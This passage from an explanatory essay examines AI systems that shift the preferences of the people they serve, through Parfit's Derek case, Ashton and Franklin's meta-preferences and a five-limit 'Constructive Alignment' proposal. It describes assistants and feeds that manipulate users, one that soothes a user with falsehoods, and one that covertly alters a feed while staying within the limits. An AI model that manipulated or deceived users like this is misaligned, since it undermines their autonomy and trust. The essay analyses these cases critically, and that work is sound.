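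They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which the words of a man named Derek are a worse guide than his choices. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy, and he does nothing about it. An assistant that acted on his stated ambition could motivate him to become a poet, and he would then dislike the life, whereas one that went by his behaviour would leave him as he was. Derek might answer that he never expected poetry to make him happy, so his ambition is not simply a mistake. Both men are invented, and the closest real evidence is the simulated Twitter timeline, where following people's stated wishes removed their opponents' tweets but kept tweets attacking those opponents.

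Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count. Each rule either allows influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the AI should often do nothing. One of the cautious rules lets the AI act only if the result is at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could have. This protects Bob, but it would also stop the assistant from suggesting an early night to Ana, who hates the idea now. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people manage to help friends whose preferences change without any theory of how to do it.

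### Which changes a person would accept

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that recommendation systems need to know how people would like their preferences to change. Such systems often change people's preferences while learning them. People want some changes to their preferences, whether or not a system causes them. For example, someone might join a music service to develop a taste for jazz. A rule against changing her preferences would defeat her purpose, but allowing any change would permit manipulation. To respect her autonomy, the designers have to know which changes she would welcome.

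Using meta-preferences gives the right answer in the two cases with identical arithmetic. Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, and Ana would like to enjoy going to bed. It works less well if the system also changes the meta-preference. Once converted, Bob is probably glad he learned what he now believes is the truth. The designers could rely on what he said beforehand, but then they would also have to rely on what Charlie said beforehand, and he approved of the thoughts that were harming him.

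*Constructive Alignment*, a proposal from a January 2026 workshop on machine ethics, is meant to avoid depending on any one moment. It would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within five limits on how the AI may change that person. The table applies these limits to Bob's conversion and to Ana's new liking for early nights.

| Limit | What it requires | Bob | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
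| Inner coherence | Urges, goals, commitments and values don't conflict too much | May pass | Passes |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person is not too dissatisfied with what happened | Passes | Passes |
| Bounded influence | Preferences don't move too far from where they would otherwise have gone | Probably fails | May fail |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual beliefs that shape preferences don't become less accurate | Fails | Passes |
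| Empowerment under uncertainty | When unsure what the person wants, the AI keeps her options open | Unclear | Passes if she can stop at any time |

Only the limit on false beliefs clearly separates the two cases. Carroll and colleagues describe an assistant that finds Alice is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages her to eat well. The limit would also rule out this assistant, at least if it soothes her with falsehoods. But many changes in preferences involve no false beliefs. If a feed gradually gives Ana a taste for short videos and she loses patience with novels, she may not believe anything false.

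For such changes the proposal relies mainly on bounded influence. Write Δ for the gap, in a given week, between Ana's expected preferences with the system and what they would have been under some baseline. The proposal requires that

sum of Δ over all weeks ≤ B, and Δ ≤ δ in every week

where B and δ are limits that someone has to choose. Suppose her taste for short videos would have stayed at 4 on a ten-point scale, but the feed moves it to 5, 6 and 7 over three weeks. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, and their sum is 6. If B is 5 and δ is 2, the feed breaks both limits in the third week. So would an assistant that gave her a taste for novels at the same rate. The proposal presents the weekly limit as a limit on speed, but as written it restricts how far her preferences may end up from the baseline, however slowly they get there.

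The proposal leaves open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. It also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or other harm, since helping that person may require a large change. These choices are difficult, and a company whose income depends on viewing time would have an interest in making them permissively.

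*Constructive Alignment* calls its five limits meta-preferences, but they are standards its authors chose, and a particular person might not share them. For example, someone who wants a religious community to transform her might reject any limit on how far she changes. Ana has said that the assistant must never alter her feed secretly, but an assistant that made it duller over several months without telling her could probably stay within all five limits.
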